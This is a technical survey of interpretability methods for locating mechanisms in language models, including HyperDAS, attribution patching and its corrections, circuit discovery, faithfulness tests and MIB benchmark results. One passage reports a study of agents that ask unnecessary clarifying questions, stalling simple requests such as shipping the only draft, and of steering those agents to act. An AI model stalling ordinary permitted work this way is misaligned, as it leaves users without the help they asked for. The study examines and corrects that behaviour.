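A language model can write the schema and apply it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this well enough, especially when the researchers marked the tokens that most affected the studied model's output. With those marks, it separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as in the human-designed schema, instead of treating the year as one span.

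Circuits that distinguished positions needed fewer connections than ordinary circuits to match the full model's answers, and orders of magnitude fewer on the task of choosing a later year. For Llama-3-8B on the name task, the automatic schema did slightly better than one that people designed for GPT-2 small. However, every prompt must contain the same spans in the same order, which excludes much ordinary text.

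### How HyperDAS finds the tokens

In HyperDAS, the method by Sun and colleagues, a second network selects the token positions separately for each pair of prompts, but the researcher still chooses the layer. For the 32-layer model, this reduces the search from 3,200 locations to 32 layers.

Suppose the base is "Vienna is in", the source is "I love Paris", and the concept is "the country of a city".

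1. The second network, a transformer with eight layers, converts the description of the concept into a vector. While doing so it can read the studied model's activations from both runs.
2. An attention mechanism uses that vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token. Each base token also has the option of staying unchanged. Its weights add up to 1, and they determine a mixture:

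   mixture = (weight for no change) × base activation + sum of (weight × source activation)

3. The network builds a subspace for the concept. It starts with a learned set of perpendicular directions and computes a vector v from the description's vector. It then reflects the directions using the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv), where I leaves a vector unchanged. A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the directions stay perpendicular.
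4. At each base token, the method replaces the part of the activation inside the subspace with the corresponding part of the mixture. The studied model then finishes its computation.

As in Boundless DAS, the weights are soft during training and become hard choices at test time. HyperDAS then keeps a pairing only if its weight is the highest for both its base token and its source token, and leaves every other base token unchanged. In the example, it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris", and the model answers "France".

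Sun and colleagues compared this with a version of DAS trained to change one attribute while preserving the others, which always intervened at the last token of the name. They used RAVEL, whose Cause score measures whether the targeted attribute changes and whose Iso score measures whether the others stay the same. These are the results for Llama3-8B, with a separate HyperDAS network for each type of entity:

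| Entity type | DAS: Cause | DAS: Iso | HyperDAS: Cause | HyperDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 |

The average of Cause and Iso over all five types was 76.0 for DAS and 84.7 for HyperDAS. A single HyperDAS network for all five types scored 80.7. For laureates and occupations, HyperDAS was no better at changing the targeted attribute, and its entire improvement came from disturbing other attributes less.

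Training HyperDAS on one attribute took about 2.4 times as much computation per pass through the data as training DAS. For all 23 attributes together, HyperDAS needed 68 GB of memory, while DAS needed 110 GB.

### Guarding against injected information

A network this flexible might learn to produce the right answers without finding where the model stores the attributes. For example, it could read which attribute the base prompt asks about and intervene only when that is the attribute it is supposed to change. It would then score well on both Cause and Iso. Sun and colleagues therefore hid the attribute named in the base prompt from the second network.

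They also penalised it for sending one source token to many base tokens. Without the penalty, the network copied the last token of the source's name into most of the base prompt. With too large a penalty, it blended all the source activations together. Both versions scored about 94% with soft weights, as did one with a moderate penalty, so their failure showed up only at test time, when each token could have only one partner.

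If a location stores a concept, the same location should work for both reading it from the source prompt and writing it into the base prompt. For city names with three tokens, however, HyperDAS usually read from the last token and wrote to the one before it. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that treated the two prompts symmetrically, the average score fell from 84.7 to 76.9, barely above DAS. The symmetric version trained on all entity types at once scored 54.8, close to the 50 that an intervention with no effect would get. HyperDAS is clearly better at finding interventions that work, but its higher scores are weaker evidence that it finds where the model stores each attribute.

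### Choosing a site without inflating its score

The RAVEL comparison used the best layer between 10 and 15 for each method. Reporting only the best layer is common, and it can make a method look much better than it is. In *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues looked for the letter of the answer in Qwen-2.5. Whole-state patching scored 100% at its best layer and DAS scored 97%, but averaged over layers, whole-state patching scored only 35% and DAS 86%.

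The perfect score was guaranteed because one of the locations, the last token after the last layer, was a complete cut. The average penalises a method for layers where the model has not yet computed the variable. Showing the score at every layer avoids both problems.

If a researcher tries 32 layers on the same test data, the highest score will probably also be partly due to luck. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this effect for probes on models of brain signals. Choosing the layer on separate validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's output only because it was chosen on the test data.

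The remedy is to choose the site on one set of examples and test it on another. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) fixed the layer and token position on validation data before testing. It also reported the full curve across layers, which was high from about layer 16 to layer 23. A broad peak like this is less likely to be luck than a spike at one layer.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) applied the same rule to agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to "Ship the Sam draft now" might ask which draft the user means even though there is only one. At each layer, the researchers trained a probe on the activation at the prompt's last token to predict whether the agent would ask or act. They then changed the activation only along the probe's direction.

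They tried two sizes of change. Suppose the activation's coordinate along the direction averages 4 when the agent asks and −2 when it acts. The mild change sets the coordinate to −2, and the strong one moves it another 6, to −8. They chose the layer and the size of the change on training cases, then tested that choice once on held-out cases where the agent had asked unnecessarily. The strong change performed better in all five models.

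| Model | Chosen layer | Depth in the model | Agent acts after strong change | After mild change | Random direction, mild change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 | 78% | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| gemma-2-2b | 21 | 81% | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 | 66% | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 | 55% | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 | 22 | 55% | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

Every intervention took place at the last token, so only the layer could be chosen. For OLMo-3, choosing it on the test cases would have given 80% instead of 72%. The best depth varied too much between models to reuse one model's layer in another.

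The random directions are a weaker control than the zeros suggest. Zavattari and colleagues tested them only with the mild change, so the fair comparison is with the 12% to 75% for that same change. Even that comparison is limited, because the asking and acting cases have almost the same average along a random direction, so the procedure hardly moves the activation. The control therefore cannot rule out that a random change as large as the learned one would also have worked.

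A second control used the direction separating prompts that told the agent always to ask from prompts that told it never to ask. With the mild change, this direction made gemma-2-2b act in all 76 cases, while the probe's direction did so in 9. In Qwen2.5-3B, the control direction worked in only 5 of 74 cases and the probe's in 15. Intervening at layer 21 of gemma-2-2b can therefore change the decision, but the held-out test did not show that the probe had found the best direction there.

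## Ranking thousands of components without testing each one

Swapping the residual stream at every layer and token of a short prompt takes a few thousand runs, which is often feasible. Smaller units are far more numerous. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that a prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind.

Exact patching requires one forward pass (one run of the model) for each component on each pair of prompts. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the total at around *nk* forward passes for *k* components and *n* pairs.

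The connections between components outnumber the components themselves. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, count 32,491 connections. Testing each one on 100 pairs of prompts would take about 3.2 million forward passes. Researchers therefore estimate all the effects at once and use exact patching only for the most promising candidates.

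### Estimating every effect from one gradient

The usual estimate is attribution patching, which uses the gradient of a metric such as the logit difference. The gradient measures how fast the metric changes as each number in an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, produces the gradients for every activation in the network.

Let M(a) be the metric when a component's activation is a, with everything after it recomputed. Let δ be the source activation minus the base activation. A Taylor expansion gives:

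M(a + δ) = M(a) + gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term:

estimated effect = gradient at the base activation · (source activation − base activation)

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the source differs from the base by (2, 0.1), and the gradient is (0.5, −2). The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.8.

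The calculation takes one forward pass on the source, and one forward pass and one backward pass on the base, regardless of the number of components. To rank components over many pairs, Kramár and colleagues average the absolute values of each component's estimates. Otherwise, a component that raises the metric on some prompts and lowers it on others could appear to have no effect.

### Where a straight line goes wrong

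The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate from the base activation to the source activation. Suppose the metric is tanh(a), which is steep near zero and almost flat above 2, and the activation is 3 in the base run and 0 in the source run.

- True effect: tanh(0) − tanh(3) = −0.995
- Gradient at 3: 1 − tanh²(3) = 0.0099
- Estimated effect: 0.0099 × (0 − 3) = −0.030

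The estimate is about 33 times too small, so an important component would fall to the bottom of the ranking. Copying in the other direction overestimates the effect. The gradient at 0 is 1, so the estimate is 3, but the true effect is 0.995.

Researchers have found both errors in real networks. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimates with exact effects in a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects. For the most extreme estimates, the metric rose quickly at first and then levelled off, as tanh does starting from 0.

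Underestimating a component's effect harms a search more than overestimating it, because a researcher may never test a component that ranks too low. If a component ranks too high, exact patching soon shows the error.

Integrated gradients reduce both errors by averaging the gradient at several points between the base and the source. In the tanh example, the midpoints of five equal steps are 2.7, 2.1, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.3. The gradients there are 0.018, 0.058, 0.181, 0.487 and 0.915, which average 0.332. Multiplying by −3 gives −0.995, which matches the true effect to three decimal places.

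### Scoring connections

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed and colleagues introduced, applies the estimate to connections. Each component's input is the sum of what earlier components have written, so a researcher can change what component v receives from component u and leave u's effect on everything else alone:

score of u → v = (source output of u − base output of u) · gradient with respect to the input of v

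The researcher then keeps the connections with the largest scores as a candidate circuit.

Some researchers measure patching effects by KL divergence, but this would make every EAP score zero. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's probabilities are from the original ones. It is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so the gradient that EAP uses is also zero there. Syed and colleagues avoid this by using a task-specific metric, such as the logit difference.

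Even a suitable metric can be flat in places. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP underestimates a connection's effect wherever the metric is locally flat, even if the connection is important. Researchers address this with two versions of integrated gradients, which require very different amounts of compute.

Hanna and colleagues mix the token vectors of the base and source inputs in several proportions, run the model on each mixture, and average the gradients. Each run gives gradients for all the connections, so using five mixtures takes about five times as long as EAP. The researchers found that three mixtures would have been enough on the tasks they checked. The mixtures also have non-zero gradients under KL divergence.

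Marks and colleagues instead blend each component's own activation, as in the tanh example. They cannot do this for two components at once if one feeds into the other, because changing the earlier one also changes the later one. They therefore work through the network one block at a time, with ten steps per block. A model with 12 layers, each with an attention block and an MLP block, needs at least 240 runs.

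Hanna and colleagues compared the two versions on GPT-2 small and found circuits of similar quality, so the extra runs helped little. A simpler method that averages only the gradients at the two original prompts was clearly worse on just one of six tasks. In the tanh example, this simpler method would give −1.51, which is the wrong size but large enough to keep the component near the top of a list.

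A ranking can be good without accurate estimates for every connection. Blending the prompts barely reduced EAP's average error and made its ranking of the full set of connections less accurate. But the top 50 connections matched exact patching's more closely, and the circuits found this way reproduced the model's behaviour better on several tasks.

### Attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues looked for the important components that attribution patching misses, and found two common causes.

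One place the gradient estimate can fail is attention. When almost all of a head's attention is on one token, small changes to a query or key make almost no difference, as with tanh at 3, but a full swap might move the attention elsewhere. The solution is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the swapped query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

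The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 10 directly but lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true total. GradDrop blocks the gradient through one layer at a time, computes a new estimate each time, and averages their absolute values. This disrupts the cancellation but takes an extra backward pass for every layer.

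The method with both corrections is called AtP\*. In tests on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most influential components more efficiently than the other approaches Kramár and colleagues tried, and AtP\* missed fewer of those components than the plain version. Cancellation depends heavily on the particular prompts, so GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many prompt pairs. For such averages, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons.

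They are less confident about using gradients for whole layers, where a swap makes a larger and less linear change. Exact patching is usually practical there. If it is not, a researcher can patch components in groups, then search within the groups that have large effects.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Relevance patching, from *RelP* (2025), keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a different signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this signal distributes the output's score backwards through the network, preserving the total from one layer to the next. Relevance patching needs only one backward pass, whereas integrated gradients need several.

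Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that most of the remaining error comes from how the rest of the network responds. Some earlier corrections dealt instead with the non-linear function next to the component. The network's total curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

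They therefore add the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½ δᵀHδ, calculated through the whole network. If the change in activation, δ, is large, they split it into steps and apply the correction at each step. In the tanh example, a single correction moves the estimate only from −0.030 to −0.118, while five steps give −0.977.

These are some of their results for attention heads. The error is the average over the five most influential heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

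| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the right name | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

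The correction worked well on names in GPT-2 and Llama but hardly helped with facts. On Pythia-410M, a single step doubled the error.

In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names, had the seventh-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it. The one-step correction moved it up to 12th.

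Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. The head in GPT-2 scores 1.32 and the tanh example about 3. On Pythia-410M, flagging every estimate that scored above 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half. It also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much.

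The computation this approach requires weakens the case for it. The score needs the same curvature term as the correction, so calculating it for every component takes most of the computation needed to correct them all. Each correction takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. For a list of suspicious heads, measuring the true effects would usually be simpler.

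Guided-AP, the method of Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, spends its extra compute on exact patches. For each layer of Gemma-2-9B, it measured 256 of 14,336 neurons in four steps:

1. Rank the neurons by their estimated effects, divide them into eight equal groups, and draw a small sample from each group.
2. Patch the sampled neurons exactly and find the median error of their estimates.
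3. Add that median to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.
4. Use the rest of the 256 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, 0 and 0.40, the median is −0.02, so the one large error doesn't distort the correction. The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. Taking the median from the neurons with the largest estimates instead increased the error in eight of nine settings.

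Guided-AP had a lower average error than spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. The error was 17% lower on choosing names, 20% lower on verb agreement and 26% lower on recalling facts. But both approaches found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so the correction mainly helps someone who needs the size of every effect.

A second version learns each attention head's typical error from earlier prompts and uses it to correct the estimates for new ones. On factual recall, this reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75% to 79%. With Qwen2.5-7B on the name task, it raised the error by 52%, so a researcher should check the correction against some exact measurements before relying on it.

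### Searching for a circuit directly

Scoring methods test each connection in an otherwise intact network, whereas automated circuit discovery (ACDC) removes connections as it goes. It sets a connection to its source value and measures how much the output changes. If the change is small, the connection keeps its source value for the rest of the search, so later tests account for earlier removals. Each test takes a forward pass, which makes the search slow in large models.

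Syed and colleagues compared the two approaches on three tasks whose circuits people had already worked out by hand. EAP recovered the known connections better on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence. On the Python task, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections worked better than EAP alone. They acknowledge that their benchmark favours whatever earlier researchers happened to notice.

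A third approach learns a mask over the whole network. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes Edge Pruning, from 2024, and DiscoGP, from 2025, as examples. The idea resembles the masks over neurons described earlier, except that a weight of 1 here means keeping a connection:

value passed along = m × base value + (1 − m) × source value

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, with pressure to keep few connections, so it can find connections that matter only in combination. However, it requires a training run for each task.

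| Method | What it examines | Cost for one pair of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | One component or connection at a time | One forward pass each |
| Attribution patching, EAP | All components or connections | Two forward passes and one backward pass |
| Integrated gradients, blended prompts | All connections | About five times EAP with five steps |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | One block at a time | Number of steps × number of successive blocks |
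| AtP\* | All components | Attribution patching plus under two forward passes, and one backward pass per layer |
| ACDC | One connection at a time, with earlier removals kept | One forward pass per test |
| Learned mask | All connections together | A training run over many pairs |

### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to build sparse feature circuits, whose components are SAE features rather than heads or neurons. They treated each feature at each token as a separate component, and the SAE's reconstruction error as another. They estimated every component's effect, discarded the components whose effects fell below a threshold, and did the same for the connections between those that remained.

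Plain attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so integrated gradients were used.

One case study examined how Pythia-70M chooses a verb after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like". The model has to match the verb to "athlete", although "managers" is closer. The circuit for this task contained 86 features and error terms. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural and directly promoted matching verbs. Others detected the boundary of the inserted clause, and the model used them to carry the subject's number forward to the end of that clause.

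This explanation is easy to follow, but the circuit accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues set a high threshold to keep the number of features small enough to label by hand. A lower threshold gives a circuit that explains more of the behaviour but takes longer to understand.

### What single scores miss

All the estimates above are meant to predict the result of patching one component. Even a perfect prediction can mislead a researcher about the component's role, because the rest of the network also responds to the patch.

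Suppose head A contributes 3 to the logit difference. When a researcher disrupts it, head B, which had been inactive, contributes 2.5. The logit difference falls by only 0.5, so A looks unimportant. Researchers call B's compensation self-repair. The gradient may not capture B's response at all, because it reflects only the effect of very small changes to A.

A researcher can detect self-repair by comparing a component's total effect with its direct effect, which excludes any response from later components. Kramár and colleagues calculated the ratio of direct to total effect for three important neurons in Pythia-12B that plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so later layers cancelled most of the neurons' contribution. The ratio doesn't distinguish between layers that reacted to the patch and layers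 that always oppose the neuron.

Direct effects are quick to calculate for every component, but they can't replace total effects. A component at an earlier token has no direct effect on the answer, even if later tokens depend on it.

Redundancy is a simpler problem. If either of two heads can supply the answer, both get a score of zero, but copying in the opposite direction can reveal them. Testing every pair would also work, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. ACDC's circuit would include only one of the two heads, because it would remove whichever it tested first and then have to keep the other.

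Adding the scores of individual components can also count the same effect twice. *Specialist Mediators* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a chain in which u determines v, and v determines the output. Suppose patching either one raises the output by 1. Adding their scores predicts that patching both will raise it by 2, but the true rise is 1, because overwriting v erases the effect of u.

Asiaee therefore uses the scores of individual components to choose candidates, then patches the chosen components together. In the experiments, Asiaee compared a base model with a version fine-tuned on a particular subject, and copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model on the same input. In Pythia-410M, patching five components recovered more than 90% of the improvement in the likelihood of correct answers on a general-knowledge dataset and a biomedical one.

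### Testing the set as a whole

A circuit is faithful if the model still behaves the same way when everything outside the circuit takes its source value. Hanna and colleagues measure this as:

faithfulness = (circuit's result − source result) / (full model's result − source result)

On the name task, GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.80 with the base prompts and 0.03 with the source prompts. A circuit with a logit difference of 3.00 would therefore have a faithfulness of about 0.79.

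A circuit can contain most of the right components and still fail this test. For the name task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that included at least 90% of the components in the circuit people had found. Its faithfulness was 0%. A circuit selected the same way for the task of choosing a later year had a faithfulness of 51%.

On verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had about 1,000 connections. They lacked the connection from the input to the first MLP block, which all the other methods ranked highly. Some selected components also had no path from the input, so they received nothing useful. A search that adds only connections leading into a component already in the circuit guarantees every component a path to the output, but not from the input.

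Exact scores for single connections don't solve this problem either. On the name task, circuits chosen with exact scores passed 0.8, while those chosen with gradients levelled off at about 0.6. But on the category-naming task, such as answering "gems" for diamonds, a gradient method found a fully faithful circuit with 2,000 connections, and neither version of exact scoring came close. Hanna and colleagues warn that the gradient circuit may have done so well partly because it left out components that normally reduce performance.

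Marks and colleagues also test the reverse by disabling the circuit and leaving everything else in place. If the model still performs well, the circuit is missing something, such as a redundant path. In Pythia-70M, disabling a few SAE features removed the model's ability to choose the right verb, while getting the same result with neurons required disabling hundreds of them.

### A working order

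For most searches, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose pairs of prompts and a metric with a useful gradient, such as the logit difference. Set aside some pairs for the final test.
2. Estimate the effect of every component or connection with attribution patching. Use integrated gradients if early layers matter, and recompute the attention weights when scoring queries and keys.
3. Patch the highest-ranked candidates exactly, in order, and drop those with small true effects.
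4. Patch random groups of the remaining components to look for large effects that the estimates missed.
5. Patch the selected components together on the pairs set aside, then disable them together and see whether the behaviour disappears.

For 100 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small, the estimates take 300 passes and exact tests of the top 500 connections take another 50,000. Together, that is about 1/65 of the passes needed to test all 32,491 connections. Kramár and colleagues use the random groups from the fourth step to calculate a statistical upper limit on the size of any missed effect. The calculation assumes that the effects of components roughly add up, so strong self-repair or redundancy can make the limit too low.

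Held-out pairs guard against scores that are high by chance, as they do when choosing a layer. They may also contain different words from the pairs used for ranking. Marks and colleagues found that components in early layers tend to respond to particular tokens, so they measured faithfulness on new data only from layer 2 onwards. Their results therefore don't show that the earliest parts of a circuit carry over to new wording.

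The final test also depends on the replacement values given to the rest of the network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes circuits that provably remain faithful across a continuous range of these values, not just a sample of them. The proof still covers only the inputs and range that the researcher chose.

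## How the methods score on shared benchmarks

Research groups choose their own prompts, input pairs and replacement values, so scores from separate papers are hard to compare. A shared benchmark sets these in advance. The broadest benchmark for this work is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025. The scores below come from the conference version, whose arithmetic results differ from those in an earlier version.

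MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, a method ranks a model's components or connections by their importance to a task. In the causal variable track, it has to find the part of an activation that holds one variable of a high-level causal model.

### Tasks, models and fixed pairs

| Task | Example | Training examples | Public test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | 10,000 | 1,000 |
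| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | 34,400 addition, 17,400 subtraction | 1,000 each |
| Simple multiple choice | "A box is brown. What color is a box?" | 110 | 50 |
| Science questions, easy | "How does a tiger get stripes?" | 2,251 | 1,188 |
| Science questions, harder | School science, same format | 1,119 | 586 |
| City attributes from RAVEL (variable track only) | "Paris is on the continent of" | 100,000 | 1,000 |

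Mueller and colleagues included the name and arithmetic tasks because researchers had studied them extensively. They included the multiple-choice tasks, which hardly any researchers had studied, to guard against favoring methods that work only on familiar examples.

The models are GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. GPT-2 Small gets 92% of the name sentences right but at most 6% of the multiple-choice questions, so it is used only in the name task.

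Each prompt comes with fixed source prompts, because a different source can change what the experiment tests. For example, if the base prompt mentions Nick and John and ends with "Nick offered a nail to", the source prompt in the circuit track replaces the second "Nick" with "Bob". This removes the repetition that marks Nick as the wrong answer and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged.

Researchers can develop a method on the public data, but to get an official score they must submit their results to a server that tests them on hidden examples. In the name task, the hidden sentences use names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

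### Two scores for a ranking of connections

MIB uses much the same measure of faithfulness as Hanna and colleagues. It is 0 when every component takes its source value, and 1 when the circuit has the same logit difference as the full model. Larger circuits usually do better, so a single circuit is a poor basis for comparing methods. MIB therefore measures faithfulness, f, at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. It summarises the resulting curve in two ways:

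- Integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) = ∫ f(k) dk, the area under the curve
- Integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk, the area between the curve and 1

Here k is the share of connections in the circuit, from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, and the best possible CMD is 0.

Suppose faithfulness stays at 0 until the circuit contains half the connections, then rises steadily to 1. CPR is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and CMD is 0.75. Random rankings score similarly in MIB, with a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75.

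Faithfulness goes above 1 if a circuit omits components that push the model towards the wrong answer. Going above 1 improves CPR but worsens CMD. CPR therefore suits researchers who want to know what helps the model succeed, while CMD suits those who want to reproduce everything the model does, including what hurts its performance. Mueller and colleagues built circuits for CPR from the connections with the highest scores, and circuits for CMD from those with the largest absolute scores.

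### Which circuit methods lead

The first two columns of scores in this table are averages over 11 combinations of task and model, with addition and subtraction counted as one task. The next two give CMD on the name task. The last column comes from a small network whose true circuit is known.

| Method | Mean CMD | Mean CPR | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
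| Information flow routes | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients on neurons | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| EAP | 0.08 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP, blended prompts | 0.07 | 1.56 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP, blended activations | 0.09 | 1.30 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | – | – | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of connections | – | – | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

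Edge attribution patching (EAP) with blended prompts has the best average on both CMD and CPR. It needs about five times as much computation as plain EAP, and the extra steps improve CPR much more than CMD, which barely changes.

The information flow routes method keeps a connection when one component's output closely resembles the next component's input. It makes no interventions, and on several tasks it does little better than chance. Methods that select neurons do worse than those that select connections, partly because MIB counts a neuron as a share of every connection leaving its component, so neuron-based circuits cannot be as sparse.

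Scores also depend on the replacement values. On names in GPT-2, EAP has a CMD of 0.03 with activations from the source prompt, 0.29 with average activations, and 0.30 with values learned by gradient descent. Source-prompt activations have an advantage here because the final test uses them too.

Scores vary widely between tasks. For Llama-3.1, the best CMD is 0.01 on names and 0.18 on the harder science questions, so a method that works on the standard examples may do much worse on a more realistic task.

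### Why exact patching does not always win

Exact patching measures the effects that attribution patching only estimates, yet it did far worse than EAP on the names task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also tests each connection separately, and those effects may not predict what happens when many connections change together.

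*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the name task in GPT-2 small. One group of attention heads normally supplies the right name, and a second group takes over when a researcher disables the first. Patching the main group had an effect of 0.14 and patching the backups 0.74, which made the backups look more important. The researchers then held various later components at their original values so that those components could not compensate. Averaged over many choices of components to hold, the effect was 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups.

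The learned mask in MIB considers many connections at once. It was competitive on CMD but did not come first, so considering connections together is not enough to get the best score either.

### A network with a known circuit

Nobody has a complete list of the right connections in an ordinary language model. Gupta et al. (2024) avoid this problem in *InterpBench* by training small transformers to contain a circuit chosen in advance. Training aligns the network's internal computation with a high-level causal model and prevents components outside the circuit from affecting the output. Some of the circuits come from Tracr, a tool that turns short programs into transformers. Others, including one for the name task, are larger.

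MIB uses a version with six layers and four attention heads per layer. Since its true connections are known, Mueller and colleagues can check a ranking of connections directly. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a true connection ranks above one outside the circuit. A perfect ranking scores 1, and guessing averages about 0.5.

EAP with blended activations scores 0.81. Exact patching scores 0.28, so it tends to rank the true connections below the others. This test can also reveal missing components, which faithfulness alone may not. But a network trained to confine a task to one circuit is probably more cleanly organized than an ordinary language model, so a method that succeeds on this test could still fail on Llama.

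### Finding a variable inside an activation

For the causal variable track, researchers submit a featurizer, the features that hold the variable, and the token positions where those features should be swapped. Mueller and colleagues tested the baseline methods at a few hand-picked tokens in every layer and kept the best token for each layer. The table shows IIA for Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over all layers, with the best layer's score in brackets. The first two variables come from the simple multiple-choice task.

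| Method | Answer's letter | Answer's position | City's continent | City's country | Carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 (100) | 77 (91) | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 86 (100) | 66 (73) | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 47 (58) |
| Masked SAE features | 80 (99) | 58 (65) | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 38 (55) |
| Whole vector | 77 (100) | 46 (68) | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 35 (45) |

DAS has the best average for every variable in the benchmark except the carry in Gemma-2, where every method is at chance. Its lead is unsurprising because it is the only baseline that trains its directions on the variable itself. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* later matched DAS on most of the multiple-choice and arithmetic comparisons.

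Ranking the methods by their best layer instead of their average would change the order. For the letter in Gemma-2, swapping the whole vector scores 100% at its best layer and DAS scores 97%, but their averages are 61% and 95%. As with Qwen-2.5, the 100% is guaranteed, because a swap at the last token after the last layer copies the source's answer, which is what the letter hypothesis predicts. At most other locations, the vector mixes the letter with the answer's position and other information, so swapping it whole often gives the wrong result, while DAS could separate the letter at almost every layer.

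Copying the source's answer does not work for the answer's position. MIB averages over pairs that differ in position, in letters, or in both. In the earlier example with the labels K, T, R and M, copying gives M, W and S for the three kinds of pair, but the position hypothesis predicts M, T and M, so only the first matches. A site with no effect would also match one of the three, so the whole vector's average of 46% is not far above a baseline of about 33%.

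For the city attributes, half of the base prompts ask about the attribute that the swap should change, and the other half ask about one that should stay the same. A method that changes nothing would therefore score about 50%. Against that baseline, DAS gave much clearer evidence of a separate variable for the continent than for the country.

Chang and colleagues object to averaging accuracy across pairs where the variable changes and pairs where it doesn't, because this can reward a method for doing nothing. They report accuracy separately for each kind of pair.

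### Why SAE features did no better than neurons

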